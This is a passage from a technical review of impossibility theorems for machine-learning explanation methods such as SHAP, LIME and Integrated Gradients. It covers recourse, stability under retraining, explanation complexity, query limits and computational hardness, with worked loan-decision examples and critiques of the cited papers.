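Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on tabular and image data. They compared what a user would infer from the attributions about recourse and spurious features with how the networks behaved. They reported the results as ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the user's threshold varies, and on which guessing produces a diagonal line.

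The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the diagonal. On tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near x0, such as gradients, sometimes did better. On images, every method was near chance.

These results show that the failure also occurs in functions that weren't constructed to produce it, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. In a linear model with half of the inputs above the mean and half below, SHAP determines every slope exactly, but the sign of the raw attribution matches the direction of the slope only half the time. Any recourse test that applies a threshold to the raw attribution has this problem, so part of the poor result may come from interpreting the attributions naively.

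The theorem does not apply to gradients, but gradients also failed in the image experiments, so those results need a different explanation. The slope of an image network may change so quickly that its value at x0 is a poor guide to how the output changes over a step of realistic size. In the calculation above, β would then be too large for the chosen δ.

### Is it the wrong question for SHAP?

Enouen and Liu (2025) give the most direct reply in *InstaSHAP*. They argue that SHAP measures the height of a feature's curve, and that tests treating it as a slope are "ill-posed". They illustrate a related error with the function cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2). The first feature's SHAP value is zero at x1 = 1/4, but it would be wrong to conclude that the function ignores x1, because the feature's curve is not zero everywhere.

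Enouen and Liu propose calculating SHAP values at x0 and at all inputs that differ from x0 in one feature. They call this collection the SHAP *trace* and point out that a user can easily answer all of Bilodeau and colleagues' questions with it. They are right, because of completeness. At each of these inputs, the SHAP values sum to the output minus the average output, so the trace gives the output up to a constant. But the user could then have looked at the outputs directly, with less computation, since a single SHAP value usually takes many evaluations of f. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend repeated model evaluations for such questions. The two papers agree on the mathematics, as Enouen and Liu accept that the theorem is correct for a SHAP value at a single point.

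The user of a trace must also add up the values of all features. Under the bank's rule, income − 4 × debt + income × debt, each additional 1,000 euros of income raises the score by 3 at the applicant's level of debt, but raises the SHAP value of income by only 2.5. The other 0.5 appears in the SHAP value of debt, because SHAP splits the interaction between the two features. With a stronger interaction, the SHAP value of income could rise while the score fell.

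Enouen and Liu regard such interactions as the true limitation of SHAP. They prove that one can use traces to answer every question about the functions in a class only if those functions have no interactions. They therefore propose training a generalized additive model on the same data and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy. If it does, they say, users can generally trust SHAP on that dataset.

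Enouen and Liu found that an additive model performed worse than a neural network in all three of the real applications for which they give figures. In predicting demand for rental bikes, the additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for the neural network. Allowing a limited number of interactions between two or three features reduced the additive model's unexplained variance to 6.2%. In classifying forest cover, the additive model's accuracy was 72.4% and the neural network's was 80.4%. In recognising 200 species of birds from photographs, the accuracies were 33.2% and 65.0% respectively. They acknowledge that the bird result could partly reflect the difficulty of training additive image models.

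Their check is useful for anyone who wants to trace curves with SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies to models that pass it. The functions f and g in the example above have no interactions, so an additive model can match both perfectly, yet an applicant who receives one explanation still cannot tell whether the model is f or g.

### Redefining the scores

The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, so developers of new methods can avoid it by giving up either property.

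Other critics judge SHAP by a different standard. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Take two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, the output is 2 when x2 = 1 and −2 when x2 = 0. At the input (1, 1), the value of x1 alone guarantees the prediction, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. But SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 0.5, the whole difference between the prediction and the average output. This failure depends on the interaction between x1 and x2, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' argument doesn't require interactions.

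Earlier examples of misleading SHAP scores used classifiers whose classes had to be read as numbers, and one could dismiss them as artificial. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) gave arbitrarily many examples among classifiers with yes-no features. They also found misleading scores for regression models whose output changes at a limited rate, so smoothness does not prevent the problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a regression model with two real-valued features and notes that SHAP keeps growing in popularity despite such findings.

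Some of these critics want to keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula and proposes a new definition of the scores that avoids the known flaws. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof applies to such scores only if they still sum to the prediction minus the average output. Even if they don't, someone would still have to show that the new scores can be used to tell how f behaves near x0.

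*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an article in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, defends flawed methods on more pragmatic grounds. It objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have defined exactly what it measures. It agrees with many criticisms of SHAP but treats them mainly as guidance for future research. This position is reasonable for a data scientist who uses SHAP to get ideas about a model and then checks them. It is a poor defence of sending SHAP values to refused applicants as advice, because Bilodeau and colleagues do define a task, and applicants usually have no way to check the answer.

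## When explanations cannot be stable

An explanation can be unstable in two ways. Two applicants with almost identical data may receive very different explanations from the same decision function f. Or the bank may retrain its model and get an equally accurate f that gives the same applicant a different explanation. Researchers have proved an impossibility theorem about each kind, and the proofs have little in common.

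### Advice that has to reverse

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies how explanations respond to small changes in the input. It treats an attribution as a direction in which the recipient should change their features. The recipient can move at most a distance δ and has a goal, such as getting a loan or raising a score by at least τ. An attribution is *recourse sensitive* if it points everyone who can reach the goal towards an input that achieves it. Any successful direction is acceptable, whatever the attribution's length, and there is no requirement for people who cannot reach the goal. An attribution is *robust* if it changes continuously with the input, without jumps. This is a weak form of stability, because it sets no limit on how fast the explanation can change.

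Suppose a lender grants loans with terms of up to three years or at least five years, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the term they ask for by at most 1.5 years. An applicant who asks for 3.2 years can succeed only by shortening the term, so their attribution must be negative, while one who asks for 4.8 years can succeed only by lengthening it, so theirs must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between 3.2 and 4.8 years. But every refused applicant can get a loan by shortening or lengthening the term, and an attribution of zero doesn't indicate either change. So no continuous attribution is recourse sensitive.

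The same thing happens with f(x) = x² if the recipient wants to raise the output by τ. Moving left by δ changes the output by δ² − 2δx, which is enough if x is at most (δ² − τ)/(2δ). By symmetry, moving right is enough if x is at least −(δ² − τ)/(2δ). If δ² is at least τ, the two ranges cover the whole line, so the attribution cannot be zero anywhere. Yet it must be negative on the far left and positive on the far right.

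The general theorem states that for every δ and τ there is a continuous f for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. It assumes that the goal depends only on the outputs before and after the change, and that the recipient has enough room to move along some line. The theorem still holds if people can change only a few features at a time. Extra features do not remove the conflict, even though they let an attribution turn from one direction to the opposite one without becoming zero. If f depends only on the loan term, a continuous attribution's entry for the term must still change sign, so it is zero somewhere, and following the attribution there leaves the output unchanged.

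### Where familiar methods fail

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of x0. Its attributions are always continuous, so it must fail at recourse for some functions. For f(x) = x² it returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0, although moving in either direction would raise the output.

Integrated Gradients fails in a similar way for f(x) = e^(−x²) with baseline 0, if the recipient wants to lower the output. With one feature, the attribution is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at x = 2 who moves left by 1 because the attribution is negative raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37, whereas moving right by 1 would have lowered it to 0.0001. Dividing the attribution by x gives the average slope from the baseline, and moving against that slope lowers the output on both sides of 0. But the average slope is also continuous, and it shrinks to zero at x =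 0.

Strong counterfactuals always provide recourse, so they must sometimes be discontinuous. Suppose a model f accepts every point on or outside a circle of radius 1 and rejects every point inside it. From any rejected point other than the centre, the nearest accepted point lies straight outwards. Two people just to the left and right of the centre are therefore told to move almost 1 unit in opposite directions, and no choice of advice at the centre removes this discontinuity.

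Fokkema and colleagues give an empirical example for LIME and SHAP, using 53 greyscale profile pictures they made with different levels of contrast. Their f is like the x² example, with contrast in place of x. It squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts a picture if the result is large enough. For one rejected picture with no contrast, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative value, and LIME, with the person and background marked by hand, gave every pixel the same large positive value. None of these explanations helps the user, because making the whole picture lighter or darker does not change its contrast.

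In some of these cases, the explanation fails at only one input. For x², the attribution 2x gives correct advice everywhere except at 0. For the circle, the attribution x points outwards everywhere except at the centre. Both attributions are continuous because they shrink to zero at that point, but people on opposite sides of it still get opposite advice. If inputs are spread evenly inside the circle, only 0.25% of them lie within 0.05 of the centre. Fokkema and colleagues point out that the set of inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual always has zero volume in ordinary classification problems, but warn that in extreme cases everyone could be close to such an input.

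### Ways out

Continuous advice is possible for some functions. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, each refused applicant has exactly one nearest counterfactual, and it changes continuously with their data. Linear models meet this condition, but it is not necessary. Under the bank's rule, income − 4 × debt + income × debt, the accepted applications do not form a convex set, but every refused applicant with a non-negative income still has only one nearest counterfactual if 1,000 euros of income again counts as much as 10,000 euros of debt. Ties would occur only at negative incomes.

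For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues determine exactly which functions allow continuous, recourse-sensitive attributions. The main requirement is a gap, among people who have not yet reached their goal, between those advised to decrease the feature and those advised to increase it. If the lender's applicants could change their term by only 0.8 years, nobody who asked for between 3.8 and 4.2 years could get a loan. Since no advice could help these applicants, the attribution could pass through zero in that range and remain continuous.

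Another proposal is to give each person a set of directions. The lender could tell someone who asks for four years that either a shorter or a longer term would work. Applicants who ask for nearly the same term would then always share at least one piece of advice, but the set would still change abruptly, because lengthening the loan first becomes feasible at 3.5 years. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining f in terms of more abstract features in which it is linear. The function x², for example, is linear in the feature z = x², but someone told to increase z must still work out whether to raise or lower x.

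### Complete attributions and local weights

Another requirement comes from ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions. Such a function divides the inputs into regions and applies a rule f(x) = w·x + b in each, with weights w and a bias b that are fixed within the region. It seems reasonable to give every input in a region the same explanation, because the same rule applies to all of them. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls this property *weak dependence*. The gradient has this property because it equals w throughout the region.

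A complete attribution cannot give everyone in the same region the same numbers unless f is constant in each region. If the numbers are the same, so is their sum, but completeness requires the sum to change with f(x).

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a broader result, in which an attribution counts as complete if someone who also knows x can calculate f(x) from it by any formula, not only by addition. With D features, w and b together contain D + 1 numbers, while the attribution has only D. Two different linear rules must therefore produce the same attribution, and no formula can recover both outputs at an x where they differ. This argument requires the attribution to vary continuously with w and b, because a method could otherwise store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits. One exception to the result is a ReLU network without biases, where f(x) = w·x, so the gradient is enough to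 calculate the output.

Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both do. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients returns (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The more important feature appears to change from x2 to x1, although the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three inputs. These attributions change smoothly, so they do not violate Fokkema and colleagues' requirement. The gradient has the opposite weakness, because it is constant within each region but jumps from (1, 3) to (3, 1) at the point (1, 1).

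Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by assigning numbers to the network's biases as well as its inputs. The output of a ReLU network is exactly the sum of its inputs and biases, each multiplied by its slope. These *full gradients* satisfy both requirements, but they include a number for every bias in the network, which may be far too many for a person to read. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the numbers into a single map, which they acknowledge cannot satisfy both requirements.

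### Equally good models that disagree

Correlated features cause the other kind of instability. Suppose a bank records each applicant's declared income, x1, and the salary paid into their account, x2, and the two are almost always equal. The models f = x1 and g = x2 then predict equally well, but interventional SHAP attributes f's predictions entirely to declared income and g's entirely to salary.

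Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about such cases for rankings of features by overall importance, such as average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model under consideration, and *complete* if it decides the order of every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to what the attributions sum to.

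The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some pair of models ranks them in opposite orders. Suppose income ranks above salary in model f and below it in model g. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income first. A stable ranking must keep that order for g, where it is unfaithful. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The same argument works for a single applicant's explanation if two models order the features differently for that person.

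The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem's importance depends on whether equally good models really disagree in this way. Caraker and colleagues prove that they do when two features are fully interchangeable. If swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the two attributions exchanged. Real features are rarely so symmetric, and the stability of their explanations depends on how the average gap between their attributions compares with the variation from one model to the next.

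Caraker and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The check covers 305 theorems and lemmas and exposed two contradictions in their original axioms. The verified proof of the impossibility theorem assumes that models with opposite rankings exist. Whether a particular training procedure produces such models remains an empirical question.

### How large the disagreement is

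Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequally a model treats two equally useful features with correlation ρ. Gradient boosting builds a sequence of trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree uses absorbs most of the shared signal, leaving less for the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the ratio of the first feature's attribution to the other's is 1/(1 − ρ²). In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Neural networks have no general formula because the ratio depends on the architecture and the random starting weights.

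For Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, they give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation because, they argue, Lasso keeps one feature of each group and drops the rest. This claim is too strong, because if two features are interchangeable and their correlation is below 1, Lasso has a single best solution on the full distribution, and by symmetry it gives both features the same weight. The ratio is infinite only when Lasso drops one of them, which can happen in finite samples.

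The boosting formula also overestimates the effect at high correlations. At a correlation of 0.5, it predicts a ratio of 1.33, and Caraker and colleagues measured 1.32 for trees with a single split. At 0.95, it predicts 10.3, but they measured between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

Rankings of features by importance can change often when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on a breast-cancer dataset, changing only the random seed, which controlled both the random choices in training and the split into training and test data. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one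 correlated pair that changed order in more than 10% of cases. Correlation alone does not make rankings unstable. A dataset of consumer loans had three correlated pairs but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

A ranking also doesn't show the size of the difference. Suppose declared income and salary are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, and an applicant is one unit above average in both. Observational SHAP, which accounts for the dependence, gives declared income 0.505 and salary 0.495 under f, and the reverse under g. The order changes, but each value changes by only 0.01. Under interventional SHAP, the values change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.

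Caraker and colleagues studied individual decisions by simulating a lender with five correlated income features. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for the refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The researchers also argue that individual explanations are, on average, at least as unstable as overall rankings, because averaging over people removes noise. But averaging can also cancel real differences. Two features may be equally important overall, yet almost every model may rank them in the same order for an applicant who is unusual in only one of them.

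### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a remedy that trains many models and averages their importance scores. The bank still uses only one of the models, so its predictions do not change. DASH reports features that are equally important on average as tied, so the ranking loses completeness. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%.

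For the two tumour measurements, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report zero with 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so there was no other average of 50 to compare with. By their formula, about 120 models would be needed to bring the rate down to 5%.

Whether this average is the right explanation depends on the question. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should not rely on a ranking that changes with the random seed. A refused loan applicant, however, wants to know about the model the lender used. If that model uses only salary payments, telling the applicant that income and salary are tied in importance is a less accurate description of that model than of others the lender could have used.

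### What complexity adds

Neither impossibility theorem requires a complicated model. The one by Fokkema and colleagues applies even to x², and the one by Caraker and colleagues applies even to linear regression. Suppose two features have equal true effects and correlation ρ. With n data points and noise of variance σ², the difference between their estimated weights has a variance of at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). With 1,000 data points and σ = 1, the standard deviation is at least 0.04 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.32 if their correlation is 0.98. More data makes the difference smaller, but either feature is still equally likely to get the larger weight. So even when a model is simple and its gradient is fully informative, an equally good model can have a different gradient.

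Complexity can still determine how many people are close to a point where the advice reverses. Suppose f(x) = cos(kx) and someone wants to raise the output with the smallest change in x. The direction they should move depends on which side of the nearest minimum they are on. The minima are 2π/k apart, so if inputs are spread evenly, 0.3% of them are within 0.01 of a minimum when k = 1, and 32% when k = 100.

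A limit on how fast f can change also limits how fast its SHAP explanation can change. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the most its output can change per unit of distance. Under interventional SHAP, each attribution is an average of differences between two average outputs. If the input moves a small distance r, each average output changes by at most Lr, so each attribution changes by at most 2Lr. With d features and Euclidean distance, the whole explanation therefore changes by at most 2√d · Lr. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves this bound, along with a version for functions that satisfy the limit only with high probability.

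The bound guarantees that SHAP is stable when L is small, but it doesn't imply that SHAP is unstable when L is large. L also doesn't measure complexity, since the linear function 1000x has a large Lipschitz constant. The function 0.01 × sin(100x) has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03. Its gradient therefore reverses over that distance, while its SHAP values hardly change because they follow the output. This stability also limits what SHAP can do. The functions in Fokkema and colleagues' proof have finite Lipschitz constants, so SHAP is continuous on them and must fail to give some people usable advice.

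Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, estimate how similar two explanations should be from the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. In their illustration, two patients have similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake and get the same diagnosis, but the boundary near them is so irregular that cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other. Their method measures distances along the boundary between points near the two inputs. A more winding boundary makes these distances longer and the expected similarity lower. They prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary always reduces this similarity (their abstract states the relationship backwards), and they use the similarity to calculate an uncertainty score for each explanation.

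In their experiments, they simplified models by penalising complexity during training. On a German credit dataset, the average uncertainty score fell from 2.67 to 0.25 as the penalty increased. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.24 to 0.08, but on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it barely changed. These results are weak evidence that complex boundaries destabilise explanations, because the score was designed to rise with boundary complexity.

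Hill and colleagues also tested BayesLIME, a version of LIME that estimates the uncertainty of its explanations without using the boundary. This uncertainty fell from 2.45 to 0.74 on the handwritten digits and by almost half on the German credit data, but hardly changed on the other two tabular datasets. These results are more independent evidence that simpler models can be easier to explain consistently. But BayesLIME measures how precisely LIME can fit a linear model around one input, and two neighbouring inputs can each have a precise fit but different explanations.

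## Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and may be hard to find

LIME can report how well its linear model fits the outputs around an input, but a poor fit has several possible causes. Perhaps no simple function matches f there. Perhaps one does, but LIME queried f too few times to identify it. Or the outputs it collected may contain enough information, but finding the best explanation would take too long. Researchers have proved limits for all three cases.

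### The shortest program for a model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(g), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No algorithm can compute K for every function, but the length of any program that computes f is an upper limit on K(f). For example, a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has a complexity of at most 32 million bits plus the length of the code that runs it, and may have a far lower one.

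Rao's *complexity gap theorem* states that an explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than f must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the two would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). (Rao subtracts a constant from K(f) in the statement, but the proof does not need it.)

The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input. Suppose a bank uses a short formula for a million customers, except for 1,000 whose decisions staff set by hand. The list of exceptions makes K(f) large, yet the formula alone is right for at least 99.9% of customers. If the outputs are real numbers, the errors can also be tiny, because Rao's lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and any other output, which is then zero.

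Rare errors can become more common when the data change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) considers an explanation that does about as well as the true model on the original data but is systematically worse in some region. If its average loss in that region is 0.5 higher than the true model's, then after 10% of the data is moved there, its overall loss is higher than the true model's by at least 0.05 minus the small difference allowed on the original data.

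To prove that every short explanation is often wrong, one needs functions with no pattern that a short explanation could use. Rao considers random yes-no functions of n yes-no features, which have 2^n possible inputs, and claims that for almost all of them, any explanation shorter than roughly 2^n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated. A program that stores the correct labels for 60% of the inputs, and gives the more common label for the rest, is shorter than that and wrong on at most 20%. Rao's own calculation supports the claim for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits. With 20 features, that is about 189,000 bits, still far more than a person could take in. But developers train models on data that contain patterns, so there is little reason to expect a trained model to resemble a random function.

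Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This follows if even one wrong label counts as more than negligible error, but not if regulators care about average error, as the bank with 1,000 exceptions illustrates.

### How the length grows

Rao's other bounds concern functions with a Lipschitz constant L, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let all d features lie between 0 and 1, and let the explanation be off by at most δ. Rao divides the input space into small cubes and records one output for each. This takes on the order of

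(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ)

bits for a fixed number of features. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two features need 64 cubes and ten features need about a trillion. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. A linear function is also Lipschitz, and d + 1 numbers describe it completely.

Rao also gives a lower bound, and says it confirms that an explanation's length must grow exponentially with the number of features, d. The bound cannot hold for every Lipschitz function, because a constant function has a very short exact explanation. Even for the worst function, the length required by the formula grows only in proportion to d.

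A different argument does establish exponential growth. Suppose the input space is divided into cubes with sides of 0.2, and f has either a peak of height 0.1 or a dip of depth 0.1 in each, with slopes no greater than 1. Two functions with different patterns of peaks and dips differ by 0.2 at the centre of some cube, so no explanation can be less than 0.1 from both. Each pattern therefore needs its own explanation, and at least one of these explanations needs as many bits as there are cubes, which is 25 for two features and nearly 10 million for ten.

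Local explanations have an easier task because the best global explanation also works in any neighbourhood of x0, so the best local one of the same length can't be worse. Rao makes the much stronger claim that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof is sound when r is at most δ/L, since f then changes by at most δ and a single number describes it well enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao splits the ball into regions and assumes that a program can return the right value for each without storing those values.

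Explaining the peaks and dips only within a neighbourhood takes fewer bits, but much of the saving comes from covering so little of the input space. With ten features, a neighbourhood with sides of 0.4 contains 2^10 = 1,024 of the cubes, so some functions need 1,024 bits there instead of nearly 10 million. This neighbourhood makes up only about 0.01% of the input space.

Real data may be more favourable, because they rarely fill the whole space. Rao proves that if 1,000 measurements vary together so that the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the upper bound is 10, not 1,000. The proof assumes that f is Lipschitz and requires the explanation to be accurate only on the data. But LIME and SHAP query f at altered inputs, which may lie far from that surface.

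### Where a linear explanation stops working

Most local explanations are linear, so in practice the distance over which a straight line stays accurate matters more than the length of the best possible program. That distance can be shorter when the function bends more sharply.

For example, the slope of cos(kx) changes by at most k² per unit of x, so the tangent line at x0 is off by at most k²r²/2 at a distance r from x0. If we tolerate an error of 0.01, the tangent line is guaranteed to be accurate enough up to a distance of about 0.14 when k = 1, but only 0.0014 when k = 100. The loss is much greater with more features. If a function of ten features is changed to vary 100 times faster in every direction, the accurate region becomes 100 times narrower in every direction, which reduces its volume by a factor of 10^20.

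The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues covers the opposite case, where someone uses an explanation too far from x0. The proof takes an explanation fitted around x0 and finds the input, anywhere in the space, where that explanation is most wrong. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x0 to that input. The explanation's largest error on this line is therefore its largest error anywhere, which is at least as large as the best simple model's largest error.

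For f(x) = x² between −1 and 1, the best straight line is the constant ½, which is off by at most ½. The tangent at 0 is the constant 0, which is off by at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of 0, but by 1 at x = 1.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy and explained 100 of its predictions with several methods. Then they altered the features each method had rated least important and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. In practice, therefore, methods score best on benchmarks whose perturbations resemble their own, and a high score on one benchmark does not mean a method is faithful in general.

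### How many queries an explanation needs

Even when a short and accurate explanation exists, someone who can only query the model still has to find it. LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way of estimating SHAP values) query the model with random sets of features switched off. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) compares this task to receiving a message over a noisy line, where the explanation is the message and each answer from the model carries a little information about it.

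Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 features matter, that the output is a weighted sum of the features left on plus some noise, and that we want to know which 10 they are. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets. Identifying one takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is about 78 bits. (Karakaya and Ercetin's approximation, k × log₂(d/k) for k of d features, gives only 66.)

The information in each answer depends on the noise. If signal and noise both follow a bell curve, one query provides

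½ × log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits, which is half a bit when the two variances are equal. At that rate, 78 bits require about 156 queries. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that below this ratio the probability of finding the right set tends to zero as the problem grows, whatever the method and even if it chooses each query in light of earlier answers. (Their printed proof also allows queries that depend on the unknown set itself. The argument fails for those, but no real method could choose them.) Their theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't settle what happens with exactly 155 queries. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, does apply to finite numbers. With half a bit per query, any method that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 148 queries.

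An explanation that gives every feature a number needs far more information. Choosing one of 100 levels for each of 1,000 weights takes about 6,600 bits, or 13,300 queries at the same rate. This is a reason to prefer sparse explanations when queries are limited, provided that few features matter.

Karakaya and Ercetin also outline a proof that enough queries make it possible to recover the features that matter, if every possible set of them is tested. They tried this on artificial models with 12 features, of which two mattered, so there were only 66 sets to test. The exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the predicted number of queries. A sparse regression like the one in LIME needed more queries, and an ordinary regression like the one in KernelSHAP needed the most. Some failures of these methods therefore come from how they analyse the answers, and a better analysis could succeed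 with the same data.

In another test, the model added up the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph, with some noise. Karakaya and Ercetin made 300 queries while dividing the picture into more and more segments. The explanation located the face with well under 150 segments, but became useless as the number approached 300. They attribute this failure to the limit on information. But a linear regression with 300 segments has as many unknown weights as answers, so it would have trouble anyway.

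The assumption about noise is the weakest part of the argument. Many deployed models give the same answer whenever they receive the same query. For these models, Karakaya and Ercetin's "noise" is the part of the output that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. They treat it as random and bell-shaped, and describe this as a worst case that gives a lower bound on the information per query, but a proof that recovery is impossible needs an upper bound. Interactions between features have structure, so a method that models them could learn from what a linear method treats as noise. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the random noise with interactions. Both linear estimators kept making errors once the interactions were strong, but the researchers did not test a method designed to detect interactions.

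Whatever the noise, an answer can't carry more information than its length in bits. If a bank reveals only whether it would grant each loan, each answer carries at most one bit, so finding the 10 features reliably takes at least 78 queries. If the bank returns a 32-bit score, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only three. The figure of 156 therefore depends entirely on the assumption that each answer carries half a bit.

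### How long the search takes

A developer who has the model and can query it freely may still be unable to compute the explanation they want. Computer scientists have mostly studied this problem for explanations with guarantees. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, much like a perfect anchor. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that someone could change to get a different prediction. All the features together are always a sufficient reason, so the hard part is finding a small one.

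Many of these problems are *NP-hard*. An algorithm that solved one of them in time that grew only polynomially with the size of the input would lead to such an algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, recount earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, and harder still for neural networks. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for trees but NP-hard for networks.

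A model can therefore be readable and still be hard to explain briefly. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study decision trees, lists and sets of if-then rules, and groups of such models that vote. They trace much of the difficulty to checking whether a model gives every input the same label. If it does, the empty set is a sufficient reason, because no feature makes any difference. For a tree, this check only requires comparing the labels at the ends of its branches. For a set of rules such as "grant the loan if any of these conditions holds", it requires checking that every conceivable applicant meets some condition, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-no feature. They also identify cases with efficient algorithms, for instance when the explanation is small or certain aspects of the model are limited in size.

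Sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful, so researchers relaxed the definition. A δ-sufficient reason only has to preserve the prediction with probability at least δ when the remaining features vary at random. Such explanations can be shorter, but they are harder to find. Fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose a model has two independent yes-no features, each "yes" for 10% of people, and approves anyone whose two answers are the same. For someone approved with two yeses, fixing neither feature preserves the decision with probability 0.82, because 81% of people have two noes and 1% have two yeses. Fixing one feature at "yes" lowers the probability to 0.1, and fixing both raises it to 1.

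If δ is 0.8, an algorithm that starts with both features and tries to remove one at a time stops immediately, because removing either leaves a probability of 0.1. It misses the empty set, which would have been enough. Cases like this are why even finding a set from which nothing more can be removed is NP-hard for decision trees.

Bassan and colleagues prove that global explanations avoid this problem. They define a global δ-sufficient reason by averaging the same probability over all people. In the example, the average is about 0.70 with no feature fixed, 0.82 with one and 1 with both. Fixing another feature sorts people into smaller groups, which never lowers the average chance that two members of a group get the same decision. Removing features one at a time therefore always ends at a set with no redundant part.

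For decision trees with independent features, this procedure takes polynomial time, although the local version is NP-hard. The same contrast holds for neural networks and tree ensembles if one calculates the probabilities from a fixed dataset. Bassan and colleagues also show that, if the features are independent, a simple algorithm that adds one feature at a time finds a global explanation within a guaranteed factor of the smallest size. For contrastive reasons, this factor grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dataset. In the local case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such factor unless all NP-hard problems of this type are easy.

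The results for neural networks depend heavily on the fixed dataset. The printed definition compares each person only with people in the dataset who have the same values for the features used in the explanation. If no two applicants have the same income to the cent, each applicant is compared only with themselves, and income alone counts as a perfect global explanation of any model. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object more generally that a dataset covers a negligible part of a space with many features, so an explanation fitted to the dataset may miss how the model combines those features.

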